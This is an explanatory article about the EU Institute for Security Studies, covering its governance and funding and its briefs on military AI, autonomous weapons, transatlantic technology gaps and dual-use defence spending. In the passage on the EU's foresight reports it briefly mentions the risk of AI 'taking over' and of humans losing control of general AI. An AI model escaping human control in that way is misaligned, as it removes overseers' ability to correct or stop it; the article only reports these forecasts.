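# The EU Institute for Security Studies on military AI and the geopolitics of technology

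## What the Institute is and how it works

The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) is the EU's think tank for foreign, security and defence policy. It is based in Paris and has a liaison office in Brussels. The Institute is an EU agency, whereas most think tanks are private bodies that have to find their own donors and readers. It was created by a legal act, member state governments fund it, and the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, chairs its board.

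The Institute works on the Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP), through which the EU's member states act together abroad, mostly by unanimity. The CFSP includes the Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP), under which the EU sends civilian and military missions abroad and develops military capabilities. Much of the Institute's writing on technology centres on strategic autonomy, the EU's ability to act in security, defence and technology without depending on others' consent or supplies. Member states disagree about how much autonomy the EU needs, and those that rely most on American protection have tended to be the most wary of it.

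### From the Western European Union to the EU

The Institute is slightly older than the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP), which it serves. The Western European Union, a defence alliance of European states that dated from 1954, founded it in November 1989 and opened it in Paris in 1990, when European defence had no such body. The Maastricht Treaty launched the CFSP in February 1992, according to the timeline in *The European Union's External Action*. The Institute's early work was closely tied to operations. The alliance had coordinated European minesweepers in the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war and again after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and one of the Institute's first books, *Western Europe and the Gulf* (1992), came out of that experience.

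At the end of the 1990s the EU began to take over the Western European Union's functions. On 20 July 2001 the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, adopted Joint Action 2001/554/CFSP, which created the present Institute. Agence Europe (2001) reported in August that the Institute would start work on 1 January 2002, keep its seat in Paris and take over its first infrastructure from the Western European Union. A move to Brussels had been discussed, but the Institute stayed in Paris, and its distance from the EU's headquarters has probably made it slightly more autonomous. The separation has been less complete since 2012, when the Institute opened its Brussels office in the Justus Lipsius building, which Cybil Portal, a directory of cyber capacity-building work, describes as the Council's main seat.

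The Council amended the founding text with *Council Joint Action 2006/1002/CFSP* (2006), after the High Representative had reported on how it was working, and replaced it in 2014. The 2014 text moved the Institute, at least on paper, from scholarship towards advice. Under the 2001 Joint Action, the Institute was to contribute to the CFSP by "conducting academic research and analysis". The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2014/75/CFSP* (2014), which is still the legal basis, refers instead to "policy-oriented analysis" and to contributing to "EU strategic thinking". It also gives the Institute the job of linking EU institutions with outside experts.

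### Who governs it and who pays

The Institute's board has one representative from each member state and one from the Commission, but only the member states vote. The High Representative, since 2024 Kaja Kallas, chairs the board and gives the Institute what the 2014 decision calls "operational direction". The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, acts as the board's secretariat. The Political and Security Committee, made up of member states' ambassadors, steers the CFSP and exercises political supervision over the Institute. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2001/78/CFSP setting up the Political and Security Committee* (2001) created the committee in January 2001, a few months before the Institute, to follow international events, help define policy and monitor how the EU carries it out.

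By 31 October each year, the director sends the board a draft work programme and a draft budget for the coming year, and the board approves both by 30 November. It can pass the work programme by qualified majority, the weighted voting that the Council uses for most EU law, but the budget needs unanimity, so any government can block it. By 31 March the director submits accounts to the Council and the board, with a report on the year's activities, which the Council forwards to the European Parliament, the Commission and the member states.

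The member states fund the Institute in proportion to their gross national income. The board may also accept extra contributions for particular projects, which have become an important source of income for the cyber work. The size of the core budget is hard to establish from public material. The European Union's official page on the agency lists a staff of 40 but no budget, and the Institute's annual report for 2024 has no chapter on finance.

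Many of the Institute's current staff are not analysts. Its *Organisation Chart* (March 2026) shows a research director and twelve analyst posts, plus nine posts attached to two externally funded projects. Two of the analysts have technology in their job titles, one covering cyber and digital technologies and the other economic security and technology. A third covers the CSDP. Nobody has artificial intelligence as a portfolio, so work on military AI has to come from people who mainly cover other subjects.

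The Institute writes for the governments that fund and supervise it, and about their policies, which creates an obvious tension. The 2014 decision guarantees that the director and the analysts "shall enjoy intellectual independence and operational autonomy", and that supervision must not impinge on either. But this independence is without prejudice to the responsibilities of the Council and the High Representative, and governments still have several ways to influence the Institute's work short of editing a manuscript. They approve its list of topics and its budget. They also choose the director from a shortlist that the High Representative submits after selection by a panel made up half of EU diplomats and half of member states' representatives. Board members have a right to know in advance when the director hires an analyst, but they cannot block the appointment.

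The publications give some evidence that the guarantee holds. Each Brief carries a notice that the views are the author's alone, and authors do criticise EU policy. In February 2024, the analyst Rossella Marangio wrote that "over-ambitious goals" had hampered the EU's action in the Sahel. This is substantive criticism, but it is aimed at the Union as a whole, and no single government has to answer for it. Publishing a paper that blamed one member state by name, in a year when that state was unhappy about the budget, would be a much harder test. Pressure from a member state would also tend to come earlier, when subjects are chosen, where outsiders cannot see it.

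### Directors and analysts

Seven people have led the Institute since 1990, the first two entirely under the Western European Union:

- John Roper, 1990–1995
- Guido Lenzi, 1995–1999
- Nicole Gnesotto, 1999–2001, and again under the EU, 2002–2006
- Álvaro de Vasconcelos, 2007–2012
- Antonio Missiroli, 2012–2017
- Gustav Lindstrom, 2018–2023
- Steven Everts, since September 2023

Lindstrom co-wrote the Institute's 2018 brief on artificial intelligence in defence. Missiroli left the Institute to run NATO's division for emerging security challenges, whose work includes new technologies.

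A director serves three years, and the board can add two more. Everts's first term should therefore have ended in September 2026. The site menu on the Institute's *Enlargement is getting real* (2026), a commentary of 5 November, still links to Everts as director, so the board has presumably granted the extension, which would run to 2028. According to the Institute's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Everts had worked for the High Representatives Javier Solana and Catherine Ashton and later advised the High Representative on strategy and communications. Such a career brings a good sense of what officials can use, but it also means that the person who guards the Institute's independence used to work for the office that chairs its board.

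Daniel Fiott and Simona Soare wrote most of the Institute's older work on defence technology. Fiott covered defence industry and military capabilities, while Soare covered military AI and cooperation with the United States. Patryk Pawlak built up the work on cyber diplomacy and contributed to a study of foreign interference that the Institute published as late as August 2024.

A newer group has since taken over:

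| Analyst | Field | Before the Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Joris Teer | Economic security and technology | The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies |
| Clotilde Bômont | Cyber and digital technologies | IRSEM, the French armed forces ministry's research institute |
| Tim Rühlig (from September 2024) | China, including its technology policy | The European Commission's in-house advisory hub |
| Giuseppe Spatafora | Transatlantic and EU–NATO relations | NATO's Policy Planning Unit |

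Luigi Scazzieri, who writes on European defence, belongs to the same generation. Jan Joel Andersson, whom the annual report lists as head of security and defence analysis, also covers defence industry and innovation. He worked in the policy office of the European Defence Agency's chief executive from 2017 to 2022. Three of the four analysts in the table came from public bodies that make defence or technology policy, or that work directly for those who do. They know the policy issues well, but may be slower than an outsider to question the assumptions behind them.

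### Publications and events

The Institute's flagship series is the Chaillot Papers, long studies that it has published since 1991, often as edited volumes. Briefs are shorter, open with a summary and usually end with recommendations to the EU. Commentaries are online pieces tied to the news. In November 2026 the menu of the Institute's site also had headings for Analysis and Books, but no longer had one for the Yearbook of European Security, an annual reference work on the CFSP and CSDP. The *Yearbook of European Security* (2014) recounts that the Institute introduced the series when it redesigned its publications in the early 2010s.

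In 2024 the Institute published five Chaillot Papers, 22 Briefs, 27 Commentaries and three longer reports, which Everts said was more than ever before. A minority dealt with technology. Three of the 22 Briefs were mainly about military or digital technology: one on armed drones, one on submarine cables and one on the older types of chip that China makes in bulk. A fourth, on using data to warn of conflicts, comes close. Several more concerned clean energy, and most of the rest were about regions. No Brief that year had artificial intelligence in its title.

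Events are the less visible half of the Institute's work. Some are open, such as webinars and live discussions on LinkedIn, usually to present a new paper. The annual conference brings together ministers, officials and researchers; Josep Borrell, then High Representative, took part in June 2024. But events are closed by default. Lindstrom states in *EU Institute for Security Studies*, a short official account of the agency, that participation is by invitation only, and the 2024 calendar lists many "closed-door" roundtables. One on 9 December brought together the Commission, national governments, industry and research bodies to work through scenarios for the supply of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which chip and defence manufacturers need. Officials speak more freely in such a setting, but outsiders cannot later reconstruct who learned what from whom.

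### How its work can reach policy

The Institute neither votes on policy nor drafts laws, so it can influence policy only through the people who do. The clearest documented way it does this is by briefing Council working parties, the groups of national diplomats who prepare ministers' decisions, each covering a region or a subject. In 2024 it held six sessions with four of these groups, which cover Africa, the Western Balkans, the eastern neighbourhood and transatlantic relations. In October it briefed the transatlantic group on Spatafora's report about the coming US election. Five weeks later, after the election, the same delegates came to Paris for a scenario exercise on what the result meant for the EU. The Institute also ran a one-day exercise on hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of open war, for the working party that deals with them.

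These meetings gave the Institute access at the right level, just below where decisions are made, but they are not evidence that anyone changed a position as a result. All four working parties that the Institute briefed deal with regions. The technology analysts reached officials mostly through expert workshops and the cyber projects.

Institute staff have sometimes been more directly involved in drafting policy. Andersson's biography in the annual report gives two examples from a first period at the Institute, between 2014 and 2017. Andersson supported the consultation and drafting of the EU Global Strategy, the foreign policy strategy that the High Representative presented in 2016. Andersson also sat in the secretariat of the "Group of Personalities", a panel that in 2016 proposed a trial programme of EU spending on defence research. That programme was the forerunner of the European Defence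 Fund, the EU budget programme that now pays for joint defence research and development. Although the Institute is describing its own employee, the biography is much more specific than most claims of influence because it names a person, a task and a document.

The Strategic Compass, the defence strategy that the EU adopted in March 2022, is a less clear case. It set out the member states' security and defence goals for 2030, from a rapidly deployable force to investment in new technologies. The European External Action Service drafted it under Borrell, drawing on a classified threat assessment by the EU's intelligence analysts and two years of discussion with governments. Borrell also chaired the Institute's board at the time. The Institute's visible contribution was a Chaillot Paper on the Compass, edited by Fiott and Lindstrom and published in December 2021, between the first draft and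 the final version.

The Institute published on the Compass while governments were still negotiating it, and the Institute's chair was responsible for the draft. Neither fact establishes that any of the text came from the Institute. A paper published while a draft is circulating may help shape the final version, or it may only explain to the public what officials have already agreed. Determining which happened would require successive drafts or an account from one of the drafters.

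The Institute's general descriptions of its role cannot fill that gap. Lindstrom writes that it is "regularly involved" in each Council presidency, the six months when one member state chairs the ministers' meetings, and that its task forces often deliver "targeted advice". The 2014 yearbook stresses the Institute's contribution to preparations for a European Council meeting in 2013. Everts, in the foreword to the 2024 report, calls it a "trusted interface" between officials and the research community. These descriptions may well be accurate, and the working-party sessions lend them some support. But they come from an agency that must justify itself each year to the governments that pay for it, and they describe its activity far more precisely than its results.

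## The briefs on artificial intelligence in defence

The Institute's fullest treatment of military AI is Fiott and Lindstrom's eight-page brief *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2018). It discusses how AI could help the EU deal with threats to its security, and is mostly about CSDP missions. Simona Soare wrote a brief on AI in the American and European militaries in 2020. The Institute does not appear to have published a paper devoted to military AI since then.

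### AI as a strategic enabler

Fiott and Lindstrom's main claim is that AI is a strategic enabler, which improves other capabilities but is not itself a weapon. They prefer to speak of "AI-enabled cyber-defence" or AI-supported supply chains, since an army cannot buy AI as a separate item. But they do not equate AI with other enablers such as fuel or electricity, because it changes how people take decisions in a conflict.

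The brief describes AI as an enabler in two ways that do not quite agree. The body says AI is an enabler by nature, while the summary says it will remain one "for the time being", because AI-enabled platforms need time to mature and human operators will keep control until they do. If AI is always an enabler, the EU can fund and regulate the systems that contain it one by one, but if that role is temporary, the EU needs rules ready for when machines start to act alone. The brief does not propose any such rules.

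### Uses in missions, production and planning

Fiott and Lindstrom sort the uses of AI in EU missions into detection, preparation and protection. Detection is the best supported of the three, because the EU was already doing it. The EU Satellite Centre, which analyses satellite images for the Union, had software that automatically found ships in open water and measured their length. Fiott and Lindstrom suggested that Atalanta, the EU's counter-piracy operation off Somalia, could build on this by combining satellite images with drone footage and flagging vessels that behaved oddly.

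Preparation covers planning, training and supply. Software could rank the options for a new mission by cost, staff, equipment, effect on local people and likely casualties, giving the Political and Security Committee a fuller picture before it decides. Fiott and Lindstrom admit that this is harder where data is scarce. That is a serious limit, since the EU has run only a few dozen missions, many of them unlike each other. Their training example is also weak. In 2016 an AI running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, beat a fighter pilot in a simulator.

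The uses of AI for protection range from software that spots unusual traffic on EU networks to medical guidance for human and robot medics. AI might also expose fake videos or help troops tell hostile forces from civilians. The brief's most contentious proposals, on weapons and unmanned systems, also fall under protection.

Away from missions, AI could help companies predict how a new weapon will perform and what it will cost to maintain. Robots could make up for a shortage of skilled workers, and software could search for suppliers while considering how secure they are. Defence planners could use AI to manage the EU's databases of national military equipment and find gaps and duplication in them.

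Nearly all of this is in the conditional. One chart matches nine types of EU mission with seven uses of AI and cites Scopus, a database of academic publications, as its source. Scopus does not hold data of that kind, so the matches are presumably Fiott and Lindstrom's own judgement. AI was already on the EU's agenda before the brief appeared. Fiott and Lindstrom report that the EU's recently revised plan for military capabilities named AI as a priority, and that the Commission wanted to reserve part of the European Defence Fund for disruptive technologies.

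### What the article counts show

Fiott and Lindstrom's main quantitative evidence comes from Scopus. They searched it for journal articles published since 2008 with the keyword "Artificial Intelligence" and found 62,000. The EU, which then had 28 members, came first by a wide margin.

| Country or group | Articles, 2008–2018 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| EU with the UK | 19,051 | 30.7% |
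| EU without the UK | 15,504 | 25.0% |
| China | 9,671 | 15.6% |
| United States | 9,572 | 15.4% |
| United Kingdom | 3,547 | 5.7% |
| Japan | 1,702 | 2.7% |
| Iran | 1,671 | 2.7% |
| South Korea | 1,221 | 2.0% |

Even without the UK's articles, which Brexit removes from the EU's total, the EU published about 60% more than China. The lead's relevance to defence is much less clear. By the same count, Iran was level with Japan and well ahead of South Korea, which is hardly a credible ranking of their ability to build AI, let alone use it in war. The count gives a minor article the same weight as a breakthrough. It probably also misses much of the field, since many researchers label their work "machine learning" or "neural networks" and publish their best results at conferences. Companies such as Google and Microsoft, which Fiott and Lindstrom name among the sources of most advances, do not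 have to publish at all.

Fiott and Lindstrom conceded that article counts are a poor guide to investment or military usefulness. They also doubted that Europe was turning its research into applications. The European Patent Register listed just over 200 AI-related patents, many of them from manufacturers outside the EU, compared with more than 10,000 for car-related products. The patent figure has some of the same weaknesses as the article count, but later evidence has supported their doubt about applications.

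### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Fiott and Lindstrom cite a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 that called for "meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems". They warn that weapons without human oversight could attack indiscriminately and that armed groups could acquire them. They also ask who would be accountable if a system exceeded the limits people had set for it.

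Yet they also envisage AI-enabled loitering munitions for troops in hostile territory. These are drones that circle over an area until they find a target, then crash into it. For rescue and evacuation, they foresee air, naval and land systems with a person "on the loop", who supervises and can step in, or with nobody in the loop at all.

The rescue systems fit with Parliament's position. A weapon's critical functions are selecting and attacking targets, and a driverless vehicle that collects the wounded does not perform either.

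The loitering munitions are harder to reconcile with it. There is no conflict if an operator approves each strike, but Fiott and Lindstrom do not say that one should. They also envisage using the munitions where an enemy can keep outside forces at a distance, and such an enemy would probably jam the link between drone and operator. An army would then have to choose between a weapon that stops working and one that picks its own target. The brief's assurance that human operators will stay in control is a forecast about immature technology, not a rule about what soldiers may do, so an EU force could follow the brief's advice and still end up with an autonomous weapon.

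The Institute does not seem to have published a later paper on autonomous weapons or their control. The EU has left the subject largely to its member states. The AI Act of 2024, the Union's main law on AI, exempts systems that serve only military or defence purposes. In UN talks, the EU has backed banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any large military power can block a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further consultations. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but they had not agreed on one when that year began. The convention's expert group had until a review conference in November 2026 to propose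 what an agreement should contain.

### Soare on the transatlantic gap

Soare (2020), in *Digital divide?*, was more concerned with how American military AI would affect Europe than with how AI could benefit the EU.

The brief begins with the US Defense Department's AI strategy of 2019. The Pentagon wanted AI to connect its sensors, networks and forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, so that an enemy would face several threats at once. The strategy aimed to keep the US ahead of China and Russia. Its public summary praised foreign allies in general but mentioned neither NATO nor the Europeans.

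Soare then explains why the Pentagon would struggle to carry this out. It depended on technology companies that did not fully trust it, and a dispute over a $10 billion cloud contract had delayed its shared store of data and algorithms. It wanted to adopt software within two years, but its acquisitions took seven and a half years on average. Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, had gone from prototype to a first upgrade in under three years, but moving a prototype into general use is much harder. Soare quotes a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which expected investments in military AI to produce usable products in 5 to 15 years. Money was also short, because the Pentagon had to keep existing forces ready to fight while it paid for new ones.

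In the third part, on Europe, Soare worried mainly about interoperability, the ability of allied forces to share data and fight together. Seven of the 27 member states accounted for 90% of European defence research on AI. If a few allies acquired advanced systems and the rest had simpler or more specialised ones, the rest would depend on those few for information, and NATO would find it harder to take decisions quickly. AI might also allow smaller American units to do the work of larger ones, which would weaken the case for keeping many US troops in Europe. Soare doubted that automated warehouses would reassure the Baltic states as much as soldiers do.

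The argument about unequal allies is persuasive, and Soare supports it with NATO's earlier experience in cyber defence. Some of the numbers are weaker. The estimate that closing the gap would cost $30–50 billion a year for a decade comes from a 2017 report for the Munich Security Conference, two years older than the strategy Soare applies it to. Soare also reports that 34% of NATO members used Chinese AI surveillance technology, but the main users of such systems are police forces and city authorities, so the figure is weak evidence about armies. The second and third parts are also in some tension, because if the Pentagon needed 5 to 15 years to field these systems, Europe had more time to catch up than the third part implies.

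Soare ends by recommending a European strategy for military innovation, including AI, with political backing, steady funding and more joint research. Soare also recommends a common transatlantic approach to governing AI, with shared standards, ethical principles and ways to measure interoperability.

The second recommendation would require the EU and NATO to cooperate much more closely, because NATO sets the standards by which allied forces operate together, while the EU regulates data and civilian AI, on which much military AI depends. Soare thought that diverging views of China would make this difficult, since the United States saw China as a military rival and most Europeans saw it as an economic one. The EU has since exempted military systems from the AI Act, which keeps its most powerful instrument out of any such cooperation.

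Soare had warned that Europeans might keep up with the US simply by buying American products. NATO did something close to that in 2025, when it bought the Maven Smart System for its operational command. The system grew out of Project Maven and is made by the American company Palantir. The purchase should make it easier for allies to share information, but it also creates another dependence on an American supplier.

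### AI in the EU's joint foresight work

The Institute has also dealt with AI through the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), in which nine EU institutions and bodies study long-term trends together. The Institute's part in the joint ESPAS reports has varied a good deal.

Gaub (2019), then the Institute's deputy director, was lead author of *Global Trends to 2030*. According to Noonan (2019), writing for the European Parliament's research service, Gaub wrote the report with input from that service, which took part in the project, and from others in the network. Gaub thought machine intelligence was beginning to rival human intelligence and that Europe risked falling behind the US and China. On war, the report mentions "killer robots" only to rank them below "more pressing threats" such as infiltration, political manipulation and cyber-attacks.

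Less than three years later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and drones became one of the main weapons of the war. That makes the ranking look wrong, though not entirely. Gaub had also warned that forecasters tend to overrate new technology and underrate how deadly fairly simple weapons can be, and most of those drones were cheap and simple.

The Institute was one of nine contributors to the next edition, *Global Trends to 2040*, in which Noonan, Drozd and colleagues (2024) suggested that generative AI could be the biggest disruptor since the EU's foundation and mentioned an extreme risk of AI "taking over". They also reprinted a comparison by the consultancy McKinsey that supports the doubts of 2018. Europe scored only 0.4 in applied AI, where 1 means parity with the leading region, or with the runner-up if Europe leads.

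The International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a Brussels think tank, objected that the 2024 report underestimated AI. It singled out the forecast that generative AI could become "a peer in human collaboration" towards 2040, which already looks far too slow.

ESPAS's *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040* (November 2025) is more urgent. It reports that some experts expect artificial general intelligence, able to do any complex intellectual task a human can, within two to three years, while others expect it in a decade or later. It treats the loss of human control over such systems as an existential risk, and adds that superintelligence is not inevitable, because it depends on choices the main powers have yet to make. The first source in its notes is a set of AI scenarios from the same Brussels think tank, by then called the Centre for Future Generations, so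 the criticism may have had some effect.

The 2025 paper has little on military matters. It predicts that AI and quantum technology will bring advantages in defence, and that brain-computer interfaces will improve soldiers' training or let them control equipment remotely. It also recommends that the EU work with partners on the risks of adversaries using AI in war. The Institute belongs to ESPAS, but the paper lists only the Commission, the Parliament and the Court of Auditors as having experts who helped prepare it. Institute staff may have attended the workshop behind it, but the Institute, the EU's own security think tank, seems to have contributed little to the EU's main foresight paper on AI.

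### Slow maturity and human control, eight years on

Fiott and Lindstrom expected AI to work alongside humans "for quite some time" before it became substantially autonomous. They gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to test. One of their reasons was the gap they saw between reading data and reasoning about it. That reason has weakened, because by late 2026 AI had largely closed the gap in mathematics and software.

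The briefs have held up somewhat better on large military platforms. Britain's Taranis, an experimental combat drone, could find and identify targets in trials between 2013 and 2015, but its development then appeared to stall. Progress on AI in combat aircraft has since resumed. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI agent from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in mock long-range combat, with a pilot on board who could take over.

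Smaller weapons have developed faster, partly because of the war in Ukraine. Helsing's HX-2, a strike drone, can find its target again and hit it after losing its signal, which addresses the jamming problem the 2018 brief left open. The company promises that a human will stay in or on the loop for all critical decisions. So human control has lasted, as Fiott and Lindstrom expected, but it has changed, because an operator who approves a target and then loses contact has less control than one who can still call off the attack at the last moment.

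Outside critics thought Europeans were paying too little attention to military AI. The best-known complaint is *Not smart enough* (2019), by Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Franke found that governments were uncomfortable discussing the subject except to talk about limiting "killer robots", and that experts on it mostly ignored Europe. The Institute is a partial exception, since its first brief came out a year earlier. Franke shared the Institute's view of AI as an enabler, but added that a technology is ground-breaking only if it lets armies do something new. The clearest candidates were autonomous vehicles and swarms, in which many drones act independently but in coordination. Fiott and Lindstrom mention swarms only briefly, as a way for EU forces to see what is happening around them.

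Franke also discussed the disagreements between governments, which the 2018 brief avoids. France had planned to spend €100 million a year on military AI research, and in September 2019 became the first European state to publish a strategy for military AI. Germany's national AI strategy had one sentence on security and defence, which left the matter to the defence ministry. Fiott and Lindstrom report both countries' general plans for AI and their intention to work together on it, but not that they differed over its military use. Franke warned that the split could damage joint projects such as the Future Combat Air System, a planned fighter that would fly with swarms of drones. Franke wanted the Commission to draft a coordinating strategy that would identify areas for joint work and set red lines, for instance on autonomous weapons.

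The EU began to take up military AI in 2019, and Franke credits Finland, which put the subject on the agenda during its Council presidency. The Institute's brief had been out for most of a year by then and may have helped officials prepare, but Franke does not mention it.

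## The case for using defence budgets to drive technology

When Fiott, Lindstrom and Soare wrote about military AI, European governments had little money to spend on it. But by the summer of 2025, NATO's members had agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence and related needs, and the EU was loosening its fiscal rules for defence and preparing to lend money for arms. In *When stars align*, Teer and Spatafora (2025) argued that governments should put part of this money into dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses. They argued that this would strengthen armed forces and create new industries.

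Teer and Spatafora argue that public money can carry technology companies through the "valley of death", the early stage at which a company looks promising but private investors find it too risky. They cite three precedents: the United States in the early Cold War, China since the 1990s and Ukraine since 2022.

### The three precedents

In the late 1950s American officials feared that their country was losing its technological lead. The Warsaw Pact had far more divisions in Europe than NATO, and the Soviet Union had just launched Sputnik. The American government responded by funding new technology, above all chips. Fairchild Semiconductor's revenue rose fortyfold as it made chips for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and Texas Instruments' sales surged when the Air Force chose its chips for the Minuteman nuclear missile. According to Teer and Spatafora, this spending led to America's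 precision weapons and its quick victory in the Gulf War, as well as to personal computers, mobile phones and pacemakers.

Chips are the strongest of the precedents, because the same technology served both the armed forces and the consumer market. But the most striking figure in the brief comes from Apollo, a civilian NASA programme that was not part of the defence budget. The government was also buying chips it needed, rather than giving companies research grants.

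China's leaders had a similar shock in the 1990s, when the United States sent aircraft carriers to stop them from intimidating Taiwan. China then built large numbers of cheap, precise missiles, which keep the US Navy from operating safely near the Chinese coast, and later added swarms of attack drones. As an economic example, Teer and Spatafora cite "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan launched in 2015. Chinese companies now have 24% of world chip manufacturing, the largest share of any country, and the drone maker DJI has over 90% of the consumer market. Teer and Spatafora also credit China with almost 60% of worldwide electric car sales in 2023, but that figure covers all electric cars sold in China, including foreign makes.

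China's military and economic gains have largely separate causes. The missiles came from military programmes, while the industries grew with the help of subsidies, local-content rules and barriers to foreign firms, all of which Teer and Spatafora list. DJI, founded in 2006, built its business by selling drones to hobbyists and film-makers. China's record is therefore better evidence for industrial policy than for spending defence money on technology, and EU competition and trade rules forbid much of what China did.

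Ukraine funded many start-ups working on drones, AI and other digital tools. About 500 domestic companies now supply 96% of the drones its forces need, and they improve their designs quickly using feedback from the front. Teer and Spatafora attribute 60–70% of Russian losses in 2024 to drones and note that Ukraine's unmanned boats drove the Russian navy out of the western Black Sea.

The military benefit is obvious, but the economic one is still a forecast. Teer and Spatafora expect Ukrainian firms to take customers such as fire brigades and police forces from Chinese drone makers. Teer's later chapter in *Defending Europe, Deterring Russia* (Everts and Scazzieri, 2026), a Chaillot Paper published in June, makes that harder to believe, because it shows that drone motors, batteries and sensors all depend on materials whose production China dominates. In the same chapter, Teer puts drones'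 share of all deaths in the war at 60–70%, which is a different claim from the one in the 2025 brief, so the figure warrants caution.

Teer and Spatafora describe three successes and no failures, which shows that the strategy can work but not how often it does. The Soviet Union spent a much larger share of its economy on the military than the United States did, and it built excellent missiles but never developed a competitive electronics industry. DARPA, the American agency for high-risk defence research, spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a programme that failed to produce the promised machine intelligence. Other countries, such as Taiwan and South Korea, built technology industries mainly through civilian policy, and Teer and Spatafora rank both ahead of China in the most advanced chips.

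The American and Soviet results seem to differ because, after the first military orders, American chip companies could raise private capital and sell to consumers, while Soviet factories could do neither. Teer and Spatafora partly acknowledge this when they attribute America's lasting lead in chip design to risk capital and foreign talent. Europe has the consumers but is short of private capital. The precedents therefore support a narrower claim than the brief makes, namely that defence money can start an industry if private investors are ready to take over.

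### The European Defence Fund and a European DARPA

The European Defence Fund has nearly €7.3 billion for 2021–2027. About €1.7 billion of that goes to digital and disruptive technologies, according to Clotilde Bômont's chapter in the 2026 Chaillot Paper. Each year the Commission draws up a work programme, asks member states' representatives to approve it and then invites bids for its projects. A bid normally needs at least three organisations from three different countries. The fund can pay the full cost of research but often only a fifth of the cost of a prototype, and companies or national governments must pay the rest. The fund's rules also bar funding for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes on people. This is one of the few binding EU limits on such weapons.

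These rules suit the fund's original purpose of making companies from different countries work together, but they are much less suited to research that will probably fail. DARPA's programme managers usually stay for only a few years and have wide freedom to choose and cancel projects. They also work for the Pentagon, which can buy whatever succeeds.

Teer and Spatafora complain that the EU's existing schemes scatter money, involve too much bureaucratic oversight and confuse the innovators they are supposed to help. They cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which called for a European DARPA, and want the EU's schemes to adopt DARPA's independence, flexibility and acceptance of risk. These schemes include the European Innovation Council, which backs breakthrough technologies, and the EU Defence Innovation Scheme, which helps small companies enter the defence sector.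 They value the Defence Innovation Scheme at €2 billion in 2025, which cannot be right because the scheme draws on the European Defence Fund, which has only about €1 billion a year. The figure is presumably the total for several years.

The brief does not explain how the European Defence Fund would have to change. At a minimum, the Commission would need to accept bids from single companies, take bids throughout the year and let expert managers stop projects that were going badly. Governments would lose some control over the annual programme, and with it some of their ability to steer contracts to their own industries. The EU has no army, so somebody else would have to buy the results. Bômont's proposal to link public procurement more closely to EU-supported projects would help with this.

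The EU's 27 governments are unlikely to accept all this, and an agency that needed their approval for each project would lack DARPA's independence. Teer and Spatafora would reply that their plan does not depend on a new EU agency. They expect member states to lead, through bodies such as SPRIN-D, Germany's agency for disruptive innovation, while Brussels coordinates. A national agency could have both DARPA's independence and a defence ministry as its customer.

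That is a reasonable reply, but national leadership would bring back the duplication that the European Defence Fund is meant to reduce. In a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Gros (2026) writes that the gains from pooling national efforts seem most critical in areas such as high technology. National programmes can also be fragile. In 2024 the Dutch government cancelled the remaining funding rounds of its National Growth Fund, Teer and Spatafora's other example.

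Teer and Spatafora want "substantial parts" of ReArm Europe, the Commission's 2025 plan for higher defence spending, to go to disruptive innovation. Part of the plan lets governments exceed the EU's normal borrowing limits to pay for defence. More dual-use research would qualify for this exemption if the EU adopted NATO's broader definition of defence spending. Governments could also use loans from SAFE, the EU's lending scheme for arms purchases, to develop technology together. Teer and Spatafora give no figures for these proposals, though they admit that technology will have to compete for money with ammunition, personnel and operations.

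A broader definition would also be easier to abuse. The Institute reports that Bloomberg quoted the brief in an article criticising Italy's plan to count a bridge as defence spending. Bloomberg wanted clearer definitions and cited the brief's support for research and a European DARPA as a better use of the money. The brief is an odd source for that argument because Teer and Spatafora want the EU to count more things as defence, though they are unlikely to include a bridge.

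The brief's last recommendations concern people and private capital. It says the EU should give researchers from the United States, India and elsewhere reasons to move to Europe, and encourage governments to ease visa rules. Defence ministries should share the early risks of start-ups with private investors. These may be the most useful proposals in the brief, since talent and capital kept the American chip industry ahead after military orders had helped put it there.

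### What the 2026 Chaillot Paper takes from Ukraine

In 2025 Ukraine served mainly as an example of what public funding can do for innovation. Everts, Scazzieri and their contributors focus more on how Ukraine buys and updates its weapons. Scazzieri's chapter criticises European defence ministries as perfectionist because they order small numbers of expensive systems that take years to arrive. It recommends that they buy "good enough" equipment, put it into service quickly and improve it in stages.

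Bômont's chapter argues that cheap devices that soldiers and engineers adapt from existing products, such as commercial drones and modified software, still play a decisive part in the war in Ukraine. So do private companies like Starlink, which kept the country connected from the first weeks of the invasion. Bômont is most concerned about the networks, cloud services and software that armies need to share information, because Europeans depend heavily on American suppliers for all of them. The F-35 fighter needs software updates and mission data that the United States largely controls, and Palantir has government contracts in ten member states.

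Bômont recommends building up European suppliers of this basic digital infrastructure while keeping an edge in quantum computing, supercomputing and biotechnology, which the European Defence Fund still neglects. Everts and Scazzieri likewise want a mix of advanced and cheap weapons. But advanced and cheaper technologies compete for money, and the evidence from Ukraine mainly supports spending on the cheaper ones. Ukraine developed its drones mostly by adapting existing products, whereas an agency like DARPA looks for breakthroughs that may take decades. Several governments' intelligence services think Russia could pose a serious military challenge to NATO members as early as 2027, and few projects that a European DARPA started now would be ready by then.

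How to divide the money depends on which wars Europe expects to fight, and the 2025 brief barely discusses that. It mentions the Russian threat but recommends cybersecurity, robots and quantum technology without connecting them to a military plan. In the first chapter of the 2026 paper, Ondrej Ditrych sets out three ways Russia might attack the EU, all of which assume that the fighting in Ukraine has stopped.

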